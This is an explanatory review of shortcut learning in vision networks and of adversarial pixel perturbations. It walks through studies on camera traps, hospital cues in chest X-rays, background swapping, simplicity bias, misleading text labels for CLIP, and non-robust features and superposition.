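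*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces CLIP's failure to the comparison between image and text. Taken separately, CLIP's representations of images and of captions do not behave like unordered collections of words. This helps to explain how caption-trained transformers can lead the ranking on visual anagrams when a model of the same kind confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. The anagram test depends on the arrangement of parts within one object and can be answered with a single word, whereas the relation test requires the model to match the arrangement of several objects to a sentence.

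## Shortcut features and why networks learn them

A network is using a shortcut when it matches a picture to a caption by the objects alone, ignoring who is eating what, or when it tells stars from moons by their position.

### Where shortcuts fit among possible rules

Geirhos and colleagues start with every rule that could turn an image into a label and narrow the set in steps. In the stars and moons example, the rule "answer star if there is a white pixel" fails on the training images because moons have white pixels too. Other rules overfit, meaning that they fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. A list of the training images with their labels would be an extreme case. A shortcut works on both the training images and new images from the same source, and fails only when conditions change, while the intended rule, here to go by shape, still works.

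| Kind of rule | Training images | New images, same source | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended rule | Works | Works | Works |

Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of images at random. If the cats in the collection lie on sofas, they do so in both the training and test images, so the test can reveal overfitting but not whether the network relies on sofas to identify cats. Collecting more images in the same way makes overfitting less likely but doesn't remove the shortcut, because the new cats will also be on sofas.

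People decide which rule a network is meant to learn, since nothing in the training images identifies it. That decision also determines when texture is a legitimate cue. Texture is legitimate in satellite photographs of farmland, and fur is good evidence for a cat if the cats to be recognized have fur. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exception, the hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. Texture becomes a shortcut when a network treats it as sufficient and is then used on animals that can't be identified by texture alone. The same feature can therefore be a shortcut in one use of a network and a good cue in another.

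### Animals at new locations

The standard illustration of shortcut learning is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a few pictures of cows to a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included no animal.

Because a few pictures are weak evidence, Beery and colleagues built a larger test from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background hardly changes between pictures from one camera, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They took a CNN already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations. They then tested it on pictures from odd days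 at the same ten locations and on pictures from nine others. The table shows the share of images it got wrong, leaving out frames with no animal.

| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping reduced the difference from 22 points to about 11, which suggests that the surroundings mattered. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognise at any location. Even with cropped images, the error rate at new locations was more than double that at familiar ones, so the background was probably not the only cause. The cameras also differed in type and lighting. Each location had its own mix of species, and a network that recognised the location could have used it to guess the animal. The experiment shows that accuracy fell at new locations, but not which cues were responsible.

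In a follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed working around the problem by using a general detector to find the animals, then training the classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. Researchers still use the original photographs to test how models handle geographical change, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

### Hospital signals in chest X-rays

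The X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals is better documented, because the experimenters also varied how useful the shortcut was. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two.

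Their measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A CNN trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

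The score of 0.931 is misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Combining the two sets raised the score because the network could rank one hospital's patients above the other's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images at all, scored 0.861.

About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. In a random pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time, and the rule ranks all those pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. The total is about 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

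A CNN trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but covering it would not have removed the shortcut. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

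Zech and colleagues then built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
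| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal at the original hospitals, knowing the hospital didn't help with diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the original hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. Overfitting can't explain this, since both sets of scores come from X-rays that the network had not trained on.

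The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced training set and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the first row. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the scores at familiar hospitals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed the network elsewhere.

Testing a network at a new hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. Patients with a collapsed lung have often already been treated with a chest tube when they are X-rayed. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detected tubes might do well at any hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department. "Changed conditions" in the scheme therefore has to mean the conditions in which people will use the network.

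Similar failures followed during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that networks detected the disease accurately in X-rays from familiar sources but poorly in those from new ones. It named differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning as cues the networks may have used. Performance can also drop within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, though such a drop need not involve a shortcut. Many developers would not notice either problem because they often test only on data from the population used for training, according to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*.

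### Objects on swapped backgrounds

Hospitals and camera locations differ in many ways at once. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the background alone. They grouped ImageNet labels into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. In one version, the new background came from an image of the same class, and in the other, it came from an image of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the information about the class in the background.

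| ResNet-50 trained on | Same-class background | Random background | Difference | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| The nine classes only | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

Guessing among nine classes would be right 11% of the time. The network trained on nine classes depended much more on backgrounds, perhaps because grass helps to tell a dog from a fish but not one terrier from another. Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by training on finer classes, which reduced the difference by only 2.3 points. Adding more images of the same classes hardly changed the difference, and Xiao and colleagues left the cause open.

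They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, found by trying many backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often a network would go wrong in ordinary use. But some backgrounds misled the network on many objects, and the most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

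According to Xiao and colleagues, networks trained on the original images needed the background to classify about 35% of them. This figure is probably too high, because it counts every image that a network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must cause some of those errors, since the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes fell from 96.3% on the original photographs to 89.9% on pasted objects even when the background matched the object's class.

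Training on images with random backgrounds, which made the background useless as a cue, raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where backgrounds help. Among networks trained normally, the more accurate ones tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone and also less misled by wrong ones, so a network can get better at using a cue while depending on it less. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object.

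### Simplicity bias

In all three cases, the training data made a shortcut available, but that doesn't explain why the networks learned it, since the animals and lungs were in the training images too. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to settle on simple rules.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature as simpler if it needs fewer cuts to separate the classes. Suppose the feature is a single number that determines the label. If all positive cases lie above zero and all negative ones below, one cut separates them. If the cases alternate in seven bands along the number line, separating them takes six cuts.

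They tested the idea on images made by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. In one class, the digit was 0 and the photograph showed a car. In the other, the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Either half predicted the class well, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. But when the digits were present, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and two other CNNs used only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs between images did not change their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

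In a further experiment with numbers instead of images, the simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time at best, while each of many seven-band features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. With that feature removed, the same networks learned the seven-band features and scored 100%, so they already had the capacity to do better.

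The networks reached about 99% accuracy on the training data, more than the simple feature alone could have given them. They had probably memorised most of the exceptions. If so, they combined a shortcut with overfitting, and too little training error remained to push them towards the better features.

The main weakness of this explanation is its reliance on artificial data. Nobody can count the cuts needed to separate cows from sheep in photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies used partly synthetic images because "feature" has no rigorous general definition. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple, though it is plausible that grass is simpler than a cow.

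### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, which depends on factors such as the feature's simplicity and its size in the image.

They generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, and set the predictivity and the strength of each separately. Since both features carried some information, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore defined

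shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one, and when the shortcut was strong enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the intended feature, with a predictivity of 85% against 90%. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in purely linear models and appeared once a network had a single nonlinear layer.

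For very wide networks with one such layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for which feature has more influence. Let a be a feature's strength and μ its average distance from zero within a class, which increases with predictivity. The shortcut has more influence than the intended feature when

a_shortcut × μ_shortcut > a_intended × μ_intended

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so by this formula the shortcut would need to be only about 24% stronger. The derivation uses several approximations, and the exact threshold should not be taken literally for a deep network. But it shows how a strong feature can make up for being less reliable.

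In images, strength can mean size. When a ResNet-18 was given pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that carried information about the label, it relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This extends Wolff and Wolff's finding about pixel count and may help explain the influence of backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the animal does.

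They checked this with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. A ResNet-18 trained to classify the birds was more sensitive to the background than was justified by how well the background predicted the type of bird. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

Predictivity and availability are not always easy to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, by its own measure, a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the true label. When Waterbirds contained several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later than another.

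### A worked example

Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs, is simple enough to follow by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ has size 5 and agrees with y in 90% of cases, so it equals 5y in those cases and −5y in the rest. The model answers +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

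loss = log(1 + exp(−y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

Both weights start at zero, where every case has the same influence. The downhill push on each weight is then half the average of y times its feature:

- **Intended feature:** ½ × 1 = 0.5
- **Shortcut:** ½ × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2

The push is four times as large for the shortcut because the shortcut feature is larger in size. If both features had size 1, the shortcut would get a push of 0.4, less than the intended feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become w₁ = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.2. The model is then right for the 90% of cases in which the features agree. When they disagree, for example with y = +1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −5, the sum is 0.05 − 1.0 = −0.95, and the model wrongly answers −1.

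Further training fixes this. The cases the model already gets right affect the weights less and less, while the misclassified 10% keep most of their effect, pushing w₁ up and w₂ down. After roughly 100 steps of this size, w₁ is more than five times w₂, which is enough for the model to classify every case correctly. After that, w₂ settles near 0.22 while w₁ keeps growing, so the shortcut matters less and less.

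But if the shortcut agreed with the label in every training case, no amount of training would help. Each update would push w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 1 to 5, so w₂ would stay at exactly five times w₁. In a later case where the features disagree, the sum would be w₁ − 25w₁ = −24w₁, which is negative however long training lasts. Fixing this requires a change other than longer training, such as adding images in which the cues disagree, as Xiao and colleagues did with random backgrounds.

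Deep networks can keep relying on a shortcut even when the training data include such cases. The linear model cannot memorise its exceptions, so training has to correct its weights. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough capacity to fit most of the exceptions while still using the simple feature. Geirhos and colleagues add that this type of loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The worked example therefore explains why a model learns a shortcut first, but not why a deep network may continue to use it.

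### Written words that override the picture

Captions create another shortcut, which is reading the text in an image. A photograph of a shop sign often comes with a caption that includes the shop's name, so reading the sign probably helped CLIP match images with captions. This often works, since the label on a jar is usually correct, but it fails when somebody puts the wrong label on an object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts how Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label could make CLIP name whatever was written on it, regardless of what the object looked like.

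Models other than the original CLIP also have this problem. *Not What You Asked For*, which studies such labels as a risk for household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, on which misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. It also cites work that traces the effect to particular attention components in CLIP's later layers. These components pass information about the writing to the class token just before CLIP compares the image with the text.

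*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of newer models. One test, RTA-100, uses 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten words attached. CLIP models with extra training against adversarial perturbations named only 31.6% of the objects correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP models did. That training uses tiny changes to pixels, and there is no obvious reason it should help with large, legible words. SigLIP2, a more recent family of caption-trained models, did best on almost all the tests, so learning from captions does not inevitably make a model sensitive to misleading words.

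Other researchers are trying to remove the effect after training. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for the parts of CLIP that cause it and suppresses them while the model is in use. Such a method also has to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, and it could cause errors when the writing is the best clue to what the object is.

### Answers from memory

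VLMs that write text have a further source of shortcuts, because they can answer many questions about a picture from general knowledge. A model that answers "four" to "How many legs does this dog have?" will nearly always be correct, whether or not it has counted. Early captioning systems did something similar. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

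Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used pictures of animals with one extra leg, such as a five-legged dog, to test whether models count or rely on memory. The pictures covered 23 birds and 68 four-legged mammals, each at three sizes to check whether low resolution caused errors, for a total of 273 images. A model should answer "five" for the dog if it counts the legs and "four" if it relies on memory.

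The title of an earlier workshop version describes counting an animal's legs as "surprisingly hard" for these models. A wrong answer could come from memory or from poor counting, but the specific error can help distinguish them. If a model is right about ordinary dogs and answers "four" for dogs with five legs, memory is the likely explanation, whereas answers scattered between three and seven would suggest poor counting. *CounterCount* (2026) takes up the same question for other countable attributes.

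In the original scheme, the extra leg is the changed condition. The model correctly recognises the dog's shape, and its error comes from what it associates with dogs rather than from a misleading cue in the picture, such as a pasted background.

### People use context and shortcuts too

Not every use of context is a defect. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, and may need those surroundings when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Similarly, when biologists labelling camera-trap images can't identify an animal from one frame, they look at the neighbouring frames and follow its movement.

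People and animals also learn rules that their teachers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues compare networks with a student who memorises a chapter and does well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. They also describe rats that seemed to tell a maze's walls apart by colour but were actually smelling the paint, though this story came from a colleague and not from a published experiment. In blocking, a better established parallel, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well. This resembles the networks that learned the digits and ignored the photographs.

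Networks and people both take shortcuts, but they differ in which ones they take and how badly they fail without them. Geirhos and colleagues cite research showing that missing context affects people's answers much less than networks'. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar view because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs without the background, but they did not test people on their images with swapped backgrounds. It is therefore fairly clear that people rely less on backgrounds than networks do, but not how much less.

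The human strategy is also not always the right goal. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine, people may want a network to improve on human judgement, perhaps by using signs that radiologists overlook. The hospital signal is a problem because it carries no information about a patient's lungs, and it would be a problem even if radiologists had used it themselves.

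## Small pixel patterns that change a network's answer

The differences that let a network identify the hospital were spread across most of each X-ray, and a radiologist had no reason to look for them. Ordinary photographs also contain faint patterns that affect a network's answer but that people rarely notice. An experimenter can change the answer by altering those patterns, while the picture looks the same to a person.

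### Discovery and transfer between networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found a very small one for every image they tried, both with AlexNet and with simpler networks that read handwritten digits. For 64 images given to AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In the published examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

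Random changes did far less harm than computed ones. On the digits, computed changes averaging about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people but left the network's accuracy at 51%.

The altered images also caused errors in some other networks, including networks trained on different examples. Images altered to mislead a digit-recognition network with 200 units per layer caused errors 20.3% of the time in a similar network with 100 units per layer, but only 2.7% of the time in a network of a different design. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in the 100-unit network. This partial transfer suggests that the effect of the changes doesn't depend only on chance details of one network's training.

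*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes evidence that the altered images form dense regions in the space of possible images, rather than isolated points. This is evidence against the earlier view of Szegedy and colleagues that the images lie in rare pockets of that space and are too improbable to turn up by chance.

### The linear explanation

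Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this vulnerability to the simplicity of deep networks rather than the complexity proposed in the pocket theory. Designers build networks to behave much like weighted sums because this makes them easier to train, but small changes to a weighted sum's many inputs can add up to a large change in its output.

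Let x be the list of pixel values, w the weights and η (eta) the change to the pixels. The new score is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

so the score shifts by w · η. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The shift is largest when every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε, because all the small effects then have the same sign. With n inputs and an average weight size of m,

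largest shift = ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per input, the shift is

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

In a two-class model that converts its score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 in the score can raise the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 95%. Each input contributes only about 0.00004 to that shift. If the inputs were increased or decreased at random, their contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights all of size 0.01 the typical shift would be about 0.015. This cancellation explains why computed changes do so much more damage than random noise of the same size.

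Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that a classifier does not need to be deep to be fooled by pixel changes. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the full brightness range. These changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The linear account also suggests why images altered to fool one network can fool another, since networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights.

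*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation's main assumption implies that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and reported that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction does.

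This rules out the strict version of the explanation. The sum could still be a fair approximation if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, and the basic point that many small effects add up does not depend on a single piece. But the sum does not explain why training would produce weights that respond to patterns people overlook.

### Useful features that small changes can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks respond to these patterns because the patterns help them classify ordinary images. Training rewards accuracy and does not favour an ear over an equally predictive pattern of faint pixel differences.

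They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is ρ-useful (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

Here E means the average over images. The feature is γ-robustly useful (gamma) if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted change δ (delta) to every image:

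E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small change to the image can cancel or reverse the prediction.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the measurements in each class follow bell curves. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and each image has two measurements. One measurement is large, averaging +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The other is faint, averaging +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. A change to the image may move either measurement by up to 0.1.

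| | Large measurement | Faint measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if used alone | 84% | 99% |
| Usefulness on ordinary images | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.64 | −0.93 |

The faint measurement is the better guide to the class, but the permitted change is large enough to reverse its sign. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives a weight of 1 for the large measurement and 0.05 / 0.0004 = 125 for the faint one. An average cat scores 1 + 125 × 0.05 = 7.25. Lowering the faint measurement by 0.1 reduces this score by 12.5 to −5.25, so the classifier answers "dog". The large weight on the faint measurement makes the classifier as accurate as possible on ordinary images and also easy to mislead, so the wrong answer is not the result of faulty training.

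In this example, ignoring the faint measurement would make the classifier harder to mislead but less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar cases without this trade-off, in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces an accurate one that small changes can mislead.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on deliberately mislabeled images. They altered each photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as something else, then gave it that label. For example, a photograph labeled "cat" might still look to people like an ordinary picture of a dog.

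They trained a new network from scratch on this set, then tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. In one version, they chose each photograph's new class at random. In the other, they chose it according to the original class, so all photographs of dogs were assigned to the cat class, for example. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

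| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the original network, learning them would not have helped the new network recognize cats in unaltered photographs. Its success means that the pattern added to the dog photograph also occurs, at least in part, in ordinary photographs of cats.

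The version with fixed labels is the stricter test. In its training images, the features a person would recognise as a dog's consistently predicted the label "cat", so a network that learned from visible shape would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained still reached 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though the visible features were equally available and predicted the training labels well.

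The same idea could also explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to mislead a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also misled most often by images altered to mislead the ResNet-50. This correlation covers only five designs, but it fits the explanation.

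### Replies to the feature account

Gabriel Goh suggested that when the new labels are random, the alteration might also very slightly strengthen some visible cue for the new class, and a network could learn from this leakage. Ilyas and colleagues report that, by his measurements, leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. It cannot easily explain the version with fixed labels, because the visible cues there point to the wrong answer.

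Goh also pointed out that the formal definition is broad enough to count a robust feature mixed with a useless but very sensitive one as useful and non-robust, although only the robust part carries information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that networks could not have learned to classify normal photographs from features of that kind, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition states.

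Preetum Nakkiran constructed another sort of adversarial example. His small changes misled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network could not learn to classify normal images from them. So some perturbations are closer to bugs than to useful features. This is consistent with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which was only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

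In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later challenged the use of the word "useful", arguing that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. They followed Ilyas and colleagues' method to build one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set, with and without labels, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the classes from what each network had learned. The table shows accuracy for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, as a share of the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

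| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Matching altered versions of an image (SimCLR) | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Removing noise from images (diffusion model) | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The non-robust features were almost useless to networks that learned without labels. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where SimCLR scored 0.791 with robust features and 0.433 with non-robust ones. Altered images transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks shared a design, but transferred well between different designs trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning.

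This narrows the original claim without overturning it. Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from a network trained with labels, so it is not very surprising that they suit that kind of training best. And a network can't reach 43.7% on unaltered photographs unless the patterns predict the class in those photographs. But the newer results contradict the idea that the patterns are as informative as a visible ear or wing and available to any network that learns from the images.

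### Training against perturbations

If ordinary training encourages a network to use fragile patterns, a different training objective might discourage it. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a version altered to increase the network's error as much as possible within a fixed limit, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error:

minimise E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

A pattern that a small change can reverse doesn't help the network under this objective, because the altered images will contain the reversed pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this training on handwritten digits, mixing altered and unaltered images. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size lowered it only to 86.2%, as expected from the earlier sum. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its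 average confidence was still 81.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the benefit could come from the images alone. They started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a particular training image, such as one of a cat. They labelled the result "cat" and repeated this for the whole training set. An ordinary network trained on these new images also became fairly resistant to perturbations, although it had never trained on images altered to mislead it. This supports the view that vulnerability depends partly on which features the data contain.

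Stronger tests have since found less of that resistance. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines several methods of searching for pixel changes that fool a network, so a network is less likely to seem robust only because the search failed. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained on such images classified 14.35% of the altered test images correctly under an older method and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Networks that learned from these images without labels gained almost no resistance. Choosing the training images carefully does not seem to be a substitute for adversarial training.

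### Features packed into too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues focused on what is in the images, while Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked at how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features without overlap by giving each a direction at right angles to the others. It can represent more if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active in any one image, because overlapping features then seldom interfere with each other.

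The cost is interference. If feature i is active with strength a_i, and its direction f_i overlaps with the direction f_j of another feature, the network registers a false activation of feature j:

interference = a_i × (f_i · f_j)

Suppose 400 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the feature for "cat ear". In an ordinary picture, three of them might be active with strength 1, giving a false signal of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The network can remove this by ignoring any cat-ear signal below 0.4. But if an attacker raises all 400 features by only 0.02, the effects add up to 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8, twice the threshold. This resembles the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels. The attacker can do the same at each layer, so the errors build up through the network.

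Such a change would look like noise to a person, because it affects hundreds of features whose only connection to cats is that the network happened to store them in overlapping directions.

#### The toy model

In a real network, nobody knows the complete list of features, so Gorton and Lewis began with a toy model in which they chose them. The input x is a list of 100 features. The model compresses it into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

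h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative offset can suppress weak interference. The length of each feature's column in W is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 otherwise. The sum of the squared lengths, divided by the 20 units, gives the number of features per unit, and a value above 1 means superposition.

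Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on inputs of varying sparsity, with anywhere from about one in ten features active to all of them. Sparser inputs led the models to store more features. The researchers then searched for the input changes that would most damage the reconstruction, limiting the size of each change to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, and the correlation was about 0.99 for one type of attack. Vulnerability dipped markedly where the models stored features in opposite pairs, an arrangement in which the ReLU removes most of the interference.

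Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which complicates the comparison. But the researchers also found a link in the other direction, with adversarial training reducing the number of features per unit at the same sparsity. Average interference in the ordinary models they examined was about twice as high as in the robust ones.

#### Evidence from ResNet-18

To test a real network, the researchers used versions of ResNet-18 that others had trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features chosen from a large set. A layer with more overlapping features should be harder to rebuild. The more robust versions were consistently easier to rebuild with the same number of features.

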